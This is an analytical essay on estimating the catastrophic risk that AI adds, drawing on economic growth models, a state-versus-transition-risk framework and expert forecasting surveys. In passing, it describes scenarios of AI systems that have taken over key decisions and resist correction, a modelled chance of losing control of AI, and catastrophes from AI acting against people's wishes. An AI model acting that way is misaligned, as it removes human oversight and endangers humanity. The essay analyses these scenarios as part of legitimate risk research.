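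For dangers without a technical defence, Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance. In one imagined system, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for signs that the wearer is preparing an attack. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

The critics reply that a government with this much power could itself become a catastrophe, and might not use the power to prevent attacks. Bostrom's defenders point out that he is analysing what such a system could achieve, and deliberately leaves its drawbacks to a fuller evaluation. If AI made this kind of surveillance possible, it might lower the risk of attacks by individuals but raise the risk of lasting tyranny, and an estimate of the risk AI adds would have to include both effects.

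### Developing protective technologies first

Many people on both sides of this debate accept some form of differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This is far less drastic than stopping technological progress, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and would regard as an existential catastrophe in itself. It can help even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because a defence is more useful if it arrives before the attack. Bostrom's examples of technologies to speed up include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes.

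One difficulty is that useful and harmful research are hard to tell apart. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen (*ASI existential risk*, 2025) doubts that people could have had the benefits without the danger. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful research would probably break down within a decade. Clancy answers that even a few years of separation could be very valuable if advanced AI is about to transform what defenders can do.

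Governments may also slow down the wrong people. A ban on a cheaper method of enriching uranium might stop companies that make reactor fuel without stopping a state that wants a bomb. Broad restrictions could delay protective technologies as well as dangerous ones. These are good objections to confidently controlling whole fields of research, but they are weaker in clear cases. Policymakers can tell, without accurately forecasting all future technology, that better outbreak monitoring is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

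The protective work also needs funding, and companies have little reason to do enough of it because its benefits go to everyone. Nielsen suggests that taxing AI companies for the harm they cause might help, much as a carbon tax does, although future harm is harder to tax than harm that has already happened.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology while leaving AI mostly unregulated, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five independent dangers and a 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be only 59%. This is a strong objection to treating defence as a complete solution, but defence is still worth pursuing because each one that works lowers the total risk.

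### AI as an accelerator

The sixth premise is that AI speeds up progress in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They estimate that each year human research effort grows about 4%, while the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches the human contribution, total research effort should grow extremely fast.

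Progress would speed up by less than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. This leaves a wide margin for the slow experiments and equipment shortages that they expect to hold progress back.

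To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

However, people would not think ten times as fast, and AI would not speed up all research equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI would therefore change some risks much more than others. Uneven progress could favour attackers if they can do most of their work on a computer while defenders wait for clinical trials, but it could also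 protect people, because many attacks require slow physical work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this acceleration to significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. They don't claim that the acceleration would be worse than progress at the usual speed. Technology can also protect people, and a higher yearly risk over a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a higher total risk.

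### Whose risk it is

A sceptic could object that this is a danger of science and not of AI, and Nielsen largely agrees. His main concern is the power that scientific understanding gives people, and he thinks advanced AI matters because it could provide that power much sooner. If biotechnology would have become just as dangerous without AI, only later, it isn't obvious whether to attribute the danger to AI or to science.

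Suppose that biotechnology reaches a dangerous level in 2035 with AI, but would have reached it in 2060 without AI. Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe from biotechnology is zero until it reaches that level and 0.5% a year afterwards.

| Risk up to | With AI | Without AI | Added risk | Added risk as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 7% | 0% | 7 points | 100% |
| 2100 | 28% | 18% | 10 points | 35% |
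| 2200 | 56% | 50% | 6 points | 10% |

Two analysts who agree on every fact can disagree about how much of the risk is due to AI solely because they consider different periods. One who looks only as far as 2050 would conclude that all of it is due to AI, while one who looks as far as 2200 would conclude that nine tenths of it would have existed anyway.

Biotechnology's added risk up to 2050, measured against a world where it never becomes dangerous, is also 7 points, because a catastrophe in that period requires both AI and biotechnology. Adding the two figures would give 14 points, twice the actual risk. The Shapley method, which averages each cause's added risk over every order in which the causes could arrive, would assign 3.5 points to each. AI's attributable share is 100% in all three rows if an analyst counts AI as a cause of every catastrophe that uses technology AI brought forward.

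The example also depends on what would have happened by 2060. If defences had improved by then, so that the yearly risk without AI was 0.25% from 2060 on, AI would add 18 points of risk up to 2100 instead of 10. Nielsen also raises the possibility that AI will find recipes for ruin that people would never have found themselves. The risk without AI would then be zero in every period, and AI would add 56 points up to 2200 instead of 6. An analyst therefore needs to estimate when, if ever, each dangerous technology would have arrived without AI, and how well prepared people would have been.

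### Longer lives and fewer catastrophes

Faster progress could bring enormous benefits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median forecast was 1.65 million with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

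By comparison, AI adds about 30,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's model of attacks by individuals. If both estimates were right, AI could save far more people from these three diseases than it killed through such attacks. It would still add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, because curing malaria wouldn't prevent one. The benefits should count when deciding whether AI is worth its risks, but not when estimating those risks.

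Clancy weighs the two against each other for science as a whole. In his simplest example, a parent can delay a dangerous technology by pausing science for a year. The pause spares the child a year of danger that would have threatened both the child and a future grandchild. But the grandchild loses 0.125% of lifetime welfare through lower income and 0.261% through a shorter life. The benefit equals the loss when the annual chance of death from the technology is (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2%. The tournament forecasts imply an annual chance of only 0.002% to 0.04%, so the parent should let science continue.

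That conclusion is less secure if extinction is possible. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts of yearly extinction risk are 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' forecasts, slowing science is the better choice in one version of his model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare.

Some technologies provide both kinds of benefit. Faster vaccine development would save people from ordinary diseases and might also stop an outbreak before it killed 100,000 people. Only the second benefit lowers the added risk, and it enters the calculation as a smaller chance that an outbreak grows into a catastrophe. Similarly, greater wealth lowers the added risk only to the extent that people spend it on making a catastrophe less likely.

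## Whether faster progress adds risk or brings it forward

If faster progress shortens a dangerous stage of technology from twenty years to ten, people face the danger for half as long. But if the progress itself is dangerous, speeding it up may increase the risk. To estimate the risk AI adds by speeding up technology, an analyst has to separate the risk of spending time in a dangerous stage from the risk of the progress itself.

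### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology, while transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new level. The EA Forum traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals pose a similar risk every year they exist. Training an AI system with unknown abilities is closer to a transition risk.

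The cumulative hazard H combines the two:

H = ∫ h(t) dt + k₁ + k₂ + …

Here h(t) is the state hazard at time t, and each k is the hazard of one advance. The earlier formula then gives the probability of catastrophe:

P = 1 − exp(−H).

Suppose technology passes through two dangerous stages, after which the danger ends. Each stage lasts ten years and has a hazard of 1% a year, and the step between them adds a one-time hazard of 0.05. The cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the total risk is 22.1%. At double speed, each stage lasts five years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the total risk falls to 13.9%.

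The fast world is safer overall, but it goes through all its danger in the first ten years.

| Period | Slow world | Fast world | Effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 years | 7.7% | 12.2% | +4.5 points |
| First 10 years, just before the slow world's step | 9.5% | 13.9% | +4.4 points |
| First 15 years | 18.1% | 13.9% | −4.2 points |
| All 20 years | 22.1% | 13.9% | −8.2 points |

Faster progress would add 4.4 percentage points of risk over ten years but reduce risk by 8.2 points over twenty. A forecast that ends too early can therefore make faster progress look harmful even when it lowers the total risk.

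Faster progress could also make the step itself more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for testing. If doubling the speed tripled the step's hazard to 0.15, the fast world's cumulative hazard would be 0.25, the same as the slow world's. In the next table, the step's hazard is assumed to triple with every doubling of speed.

| Speed | Years in the two stages | State hazard | Hazard of the step | Total risk |
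|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 34.1% |
| Normal | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22.1% |
| 1.4 times | 14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 20.4% |
| Double | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 22.1% |
| Four times | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 39.3% |

The safest speed here is about 1.4 times normal. Stopping in the first stage would avoid the step, but the hazard of 1% a year would continue. After 25 years, the world that stopped would have accumulated as much risk as the slow world faces in total, and its cumulative risk would keep growing.

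### Why acceleration can lower the total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this reasoning into an economic model of existential catastrophe. In its simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A, which keeps rising. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ (δ(A) / speed of progress at A) dA.

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so it can't raise the cumulative hazard, H. If the hazard rate doesn't eventually fall towards zero fast enough, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, even if progress speeds up or slows down by a constant factor. If the rate does fall fast enough, faster progress lowers the total risk.

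In this model, stagnation ends in catastrophe because any constant hazard eventually produces one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

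The simple version gives no reason to expect technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky technology. The hazard rate becomes

δ = constant × A^α × x^β,

where x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They assume that α is positive, so new technology raises the hazard if nobody responds. They also assume that β is larger than α, which means people could always lower the hazard by keeping their consumption at its current level and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

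In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, and its hazard rises. As it gets richer, it shifts spending towards safety, as in the models Clancy describes, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, long-term survival depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which the number γ measures. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and when it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The planner spends enough on safety for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates.

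In their illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. The chance of avoiding catastrophe from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The leap would still increase the risk at first. With their figures, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years would rise from 1.1% to 1.3%, because the world would skip the next decade and immediately face the higher hazard of the decade after. The leap reduces the total risk only over periods of roughly a century or more, so it would appear harmful in an estimate of added risk up to 2050.

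The simulation also requires people to give up more than two thirds of their potential consumption a century after the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider this far too low as a measure of the total sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and safety work with other aims, but it is vastly less than two thirds of potential consumption.

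### When the result fails

The result assumes that progress speeds up everything that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year, and better policies alone would cut it to a quarter of that after ten years and a ninth after twenty. If technology becomes 1.4 times as dangerous after ten years and 1.7 times after twenty, following a square-root curve, the total risk of catastrophe is 18%. If, with faster progress, it becomes twice as dangerous after ten years and three times after twenty, and keeps rising in a straight line, the hazard falls too slowly and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Over the first century alone, the risk is 13% in the first case and 21% in the second.

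Protection may also be too weak to keep up with the danger, even if everyone wants it. If β is no larger than α, the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to let consumption fall to zero. In the original paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner similarly concluded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

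According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the original model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. If so, a society that consumed less would not necessarily be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model answers this criticism. It makes the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the hazard as far as necessary.

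Actual policy may be much worse than the planner's policy in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe. They also say their model is not a reason to oppose regulating risky technology, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation forward.

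Transition risk is the other main exception. Suppose the yearly hazard during an advance is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time each advance takes, so it multiplies the total hazard of each advance by 2^(ζ − 1). Faster progress makes no difference to that total when ζ is 1 and adds risk when ζ is higher. The tripling in the two-stage example corresponds to a ζ of about 2.6.

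If a planner responds optimally, a brief acceleration can reduce transition risk even at higher values of ζ. Once safety spending is under way, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure protects against all experiments running at the time. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

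In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, quotes their explanation that this rate can be finite when haste makes transitions more dangerous, but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". The two-stage example fits this description, with a safest speed of 1.4 times normal. Slowing down does reduce the risk when progress is faster than the safest speed, so 2PM overstates the result when it takes the paper to mean that slowing down almost never helps.

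### Models in which AI-driven growth is dangerous

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about growth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The term "p(doom)" means the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In one of their scenarios, AI has taken over the main decisions and runs a fast-growing economy. Its goals were good at first, but nobody can correct them. It spends nothing on safety because it doesn't respond to the dangers that growth creates, such as new weapons or pollution.

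In one version, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at subsistence level and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is ε × g × t, where ε measures how dangerous growth is. The expected time until extinction is

√(π / (2 × ε × g)).

With an ε of 0.001, this is about 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. Faster growth brings extinction closer because nothing ever reduces the risk.

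Nobody responds to the danger in Growiec and Prettner's model, which is the main reason their result differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI whose goals could be corrected would notice the hazard and reduce it, producing the same rise and fall in risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner find. They also assume there is no existential risk without an AI takeover, so giving up fast growth is perfectly safe in their model, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a world that is already dangerous.

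In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. As Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) explains, a planner in his simple model chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as choosing how many years to use it. More use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the welfare of those who survive.

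Suppose each year of use makes people 10% richer and carries an extinction hazard of 1%, and that life at today's income is worth 4 units of welfare. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable (γ = 1), the planner maximises

exp(−0.01T) × (4 + 0.1T)

and uses AI for 60 years, accepting a 45% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (γ = 2), the planner stops after about eight years, with a risk of about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on γ.

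Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that each advance in Jones's model carries the same danger however quickly it happens. Going through the same advances in half the time would leave the total risk unchanged, and only stopping earlier would lower it. This is the case where ζ equals 1 and there is no state risk.

The same γ that makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model makes AI-driven growth hardly worth any risk in the other two. When people care less about getting richer, they are more willing to pay for safety, but they also have less to gain from a dangerous source of wealth. Growiec and Prettner calculate what chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept for 30% growth, with future welfare discounted at 3% a year. The answer is 45% when γ is 1 and 0.28% when γ is 1.5. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of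 0.0028.)

These percentages are the most risk a planner would accept, not estimates of the risk AI adds. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations, but that any investment in reducing the risk is "really valuable".

### Clancy's cost of faster science

Clancy uses forecasts to compare the benefits of faster science with the danger of engineered pandemics. He supposes that advances in biology will at some point make such pandemics more common or more deadly, and he calls the period that follows the "time of perils". Faster science makes people healthier and richer sooner, but it also brings that period forward.

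He uses the tournament's yearly risks to calculate how much the danger would raise the average person's yearly chance of dying, so that he can weigh it against the gains in health and income. For example, a 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity adds 0.01 percentage points to the average person's yearly chance of dying.

In Clancy's main model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality and can't end civilisation. With today's population, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year. The superforecasters' answers imply roughly 160,000, and the specialists' imply 3.2 million, about a quarter of the break-even level. Clancy found that this result holds under a range of assumptions about population growth, health and when the dangers begin.

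The case for slowing science therefore depends on how likely a pandemic is to end civilisation. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates of that risk, which are much lower and support faster science.

Faster science can pass this test and still add risk. If the time of perils starts a year earlier and never ends, people face an extra year of it, however large the other benefits are. But if later science ends the danger, faster science could shorten the time of perils, which Clancy discusses as a possible reason to speed it up.

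He also describes the opposite case, in which AI developed outside academic science provides the defence. Suppose the danger would begin in 2040 and AI would end it in 2050. If faster biology brings the start forward to 2038 but doesn't affect AI, the dangerous period grows from ten years to twelve. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 5.8%. AI that speeds up both biology and the defences against its dangers could lengthen or shorten the dangerous period.

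### What decides the matter for AI

Faster progress can reduce total risk by shortening exposure only if the danger ends, or becomes very small, at some level of technology. The next table shows how much this matters in the two-stage example, with the second stage's hazard raised to 2% a year and different assumptions about what ends the danger.

| What ends the danger | Slow world | Fast world |
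|---|---|---|
| Technology moves past the second stage | 29.5% | 18.1% |
| Institutions are ready in year 20, whatever the technology | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| Nothing (risk over the first 40 years) | 52.8% | 55.1% |

Faster progress helps a great deal in the first case but hurts in the other two, where it only brings the more dangerous stage sooner. There is little evidence about which case applies to AI. The tournament's forecasts for engineered pathogens fall after 2050, which fits the first case but is weak evidence for it, and eighty years of technological progress haven't ended the danger from nuclear weapons.

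Institutions may need calendar time because laws, treaties and safety standards depend on people learning what a technology does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. AI could help institutions work faster, but it can't quickly show how people will misuse a technology over ten years.

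Whether protection keeps pace also depends on what people do with any extra time. Gan models an AI company during rapid progress and assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development takes 18 months at full speed, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down without doing more safety work spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged.

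The result changes if the company delays its original development path and first puts all its computing power into safety research. In Gan's scenario, such a plan can cut the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 8% figure already assumes the lowest research productivity at which the plan can meet both its monthly risk limit and its deadline.

More safety research can also increase protection. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, without postponing any advance in AI. That lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in the same scenario. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides very little, a slowdown may only prolong the danger.

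## What forecasters say about AI's share of catastrophic risk

No experiment can show whether AI will speed up dangers more than protection, so researchers also ask forecasters for an overall judgment. Published answers often give AI's share of the total, for example two thirds of the catastrophic risk this century. This attributable share can be very different from the risk AI adds.

Epidemiologists use shares like this when a disease has more than one cause. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and together they are much worse than either alone. The figures below are invented but follow that pattern.

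| Workers | Lung cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither smoke nor breathe asbestos | 1 |
| Breathe asbestos only | 5 |
| Smoke only | 10 |
| Do both | 50 |

If the workers in the last row had never smoked, they would have had 5 cancers instead of 50, so smoking's share is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Without asbestos they would have had 10, so asbestos's share is 80%. The shares add up to 170% because 36 of the 50 cancers needed both causes and count toward both shares. In the same way, a nuclear war that starts because an AI system misreads a radar signal counts in full toward both AI's share and nuclear weapons' share.

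Smoking's share comes from a comparison with people who don't smoke, so multiplying it by the total gives the added risk: 90% of 50 is 45. Forecasters usually estimate something else, the chance of a catastrophe that has AI among its causes. Some of those catastrophes would have happened without AI. AI may also prevent others, and a catastrophe that never happens can't appear in anyone's count. So

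added risk = AI-related risk − the part of it that would exist anyway − risk that AI prevents.

Suppose the total risk with AI is 12%, of which 8 percentage points are AI-related. Three of those 8 points come from wars that leaders would have fought without AI, and AI prevents another 3 points of risk, for example through faster vaccine development. AI's share of the total risk is 67% (8 of 12 points), but AI adds only 8 − 3 − 3 = 2 points to the 10% risk that would exist without it.

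### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to compare AI with other dangers in this way. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. They finished in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities that each danger would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

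| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Pathogens | – | – | 1.8% |
| Natural events other than disease | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

Dividing the AI row by the last row gives AI a share of about 1% by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. The superforecasters thought AI was about half as dangerous as nuclear weapons over the century and hardly dangerous before 2030.

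The questions did little to separate the causes of catastrophe. In borderline cases, the nuclear question treated nuclear weapons as the cause only if the event would have been much less likely had they failed. A nuclear war started by an AI system would therefore count as nuclear. It could also count as an AI catastrophe, since Hadshar lists nuclear and biological weapons among the means that forecasters thought an AI might use. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the nuclear forecasts includes AI's effect on nuclear risk among the participants' uncertainties, so the 4% already contains some risk from AI.

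Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers asked about biological catastrophes only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared that discussing them might produce dangerous information. The 1.8% is the sum of two medians from the later survey, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones.

Participants answered the any-cause question separately from the others, and it counts an event with two causes only once. If causes overlap, the total should be lower than the sum of the rows, but the total is 9.05% and the rows add up to 7.98%. At least one percentage point of risk must come from dangers that had no question of their own or from inconsistencies between the medians.

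The mismatch is much larger for human extinction. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural events add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The AI median, 0.38%, is 38% of the any-cause figure and 81% of the sum for the named causes, so AI's share of extinction risk in this tournament depends on which total is used.

Specialists gave higher figures for all three main dangers.

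| Danger by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 3.85% | 2.1 |

Experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%, so specialists exaggerating the importance of their own subject doesn't explain the nuclear gap. The biological figure comes from only seven people.

The AI specialists' 12% can't be divided by the superforecasters' 9.05%, since that would give AI a 133% share of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts of all kinds put the risk from any cause at 20%. Dividing 12% by 20% gives 60%, but this also mixes two groups, because most of those experts were not AI specialists. The three specialist forecasts add up to nearly 24%, which is more than the experts' total.

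### Rapid and slow progress

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute surveys repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold but asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios for AI by 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

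| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, median expert | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress, median expert | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

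With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also divided each person's AI forecast by their forecast for any cause. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, and the added risk can be calculated from that.

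| Risk by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Other | 4.7% (inferred) | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Any cause | 6.7% (inferred) | 15% | 8.3 points |

On these figures, rapid progress adds about 8 percentage points of risk over slow progress, nearly all of it AI-related. Total risk rises only about 2.2-fold because the fivefold increase applies only to AI-related catastrophes. At constant rates, the added risk is about 0.13 points a year, roughly a tenth of the 1.2 points that the 2025 survey on epidemics implies. However, a tenth of humanity is about 8,000 times as many people as the 100,000 in that survey.

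The slow world used for comparison still includes AI, so the 8-point difference isn't the total risk from AI. AI may also account for some of the 2% risk in that world.

The inferred total is also shaky, because medians don't have to fit together. Consider three imaginary forecasters in the slow world.

| | AI-related | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2% | 20% | 10% |
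| Second forecaster | 1.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Third forecaster | 9% | 15% | 60% |
| Median | 2% | 15% | 30% |

This hypothetical panel has the same medians as the real one for AI-related risk and for AI's share. Dividing the first by the second again gives 6.7%, but the panel's median risk from any cause is 15%. If the real panel were like this, the median risk from any cause would be the same in both worlds, with no 8-point difference.

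An error that large is unlikely, because the three medians for rapid progress are consistent with each other (10% is two thirds of 15%) and a larger panel should produce fewer accidents of this kind. Rounding matters less. If the "roughly 30%" were really 25% or 35%, the added risk would be 7 or 9.3 points. It would be better to subtract each person's slow-progress forecast from their rapid-progress forecast and take the median of the differences.

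### When a catastrophe counts as AI-related

In its summary, the institute describes the catastrophe in the AI question as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A nuclear war in which an AI system gave leaders bad advice would be AI-related, but it is much less clear that AI would have directly caused it.

Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk of catastrophe at 15%. Six percentage points come from AI systems acting against people's wishes, four from wars and epidemics in which people had help from AI, and five from events that don't involve AI. AI's share is 40% if only the first group counts and 67% if the second does too, although the forecast and the risk AI adds are the same in both cases.

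The experts' written reasons suggest that this ambiguity affected the results. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and saw the dangers without AI as substantial. They may disagree partly about what will happen and partly just about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The same problem arose in a set of risk estimates from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), where one participant noted that another category overlapped with AI and was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI.

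Entanglement should also affect the inferred figures. If AI comes to play a part in most wars and epidemics, some catastrophes should move from the table's "other" row to its AI-related row, even if none becomes more likely. The "other" risk would then be clearly lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and lower still if experts expected advanced AI to prevent pandemics. The figures show no such fall, but they are too rough to rule one out.

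A survey could avoid most of this difficulty by dropping the label and asking only for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at each level of AI progress. The difference between the answers would be the added risk. Wave 9 asked about cybercrime losses in nearly this way. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. Rapid progress therefore adds $24 billion, or 52%, to the losses expected with slow progress, without anyone having to decide which frauds count as AI-related.

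### Forecasts with lower thresholds

Wave 9 also covered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

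Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, whereas in 2022 they had been far less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The two groups seem to agree that AI will do serious harm, but they disagree about how often such harm grows into a catastrophe.

The tables above count only events that pass a threshold of deaths, so they leave out some other kinds of harm. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people.

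A much larger study gives figures that look far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 about 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

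| Risk | If organisations continue as now | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

In Wave 9, by contrast, the median expert put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. Most of the gap comes from the different thresholds for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, while Wave 9's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million. They also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy or privacy, even if nobody died. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

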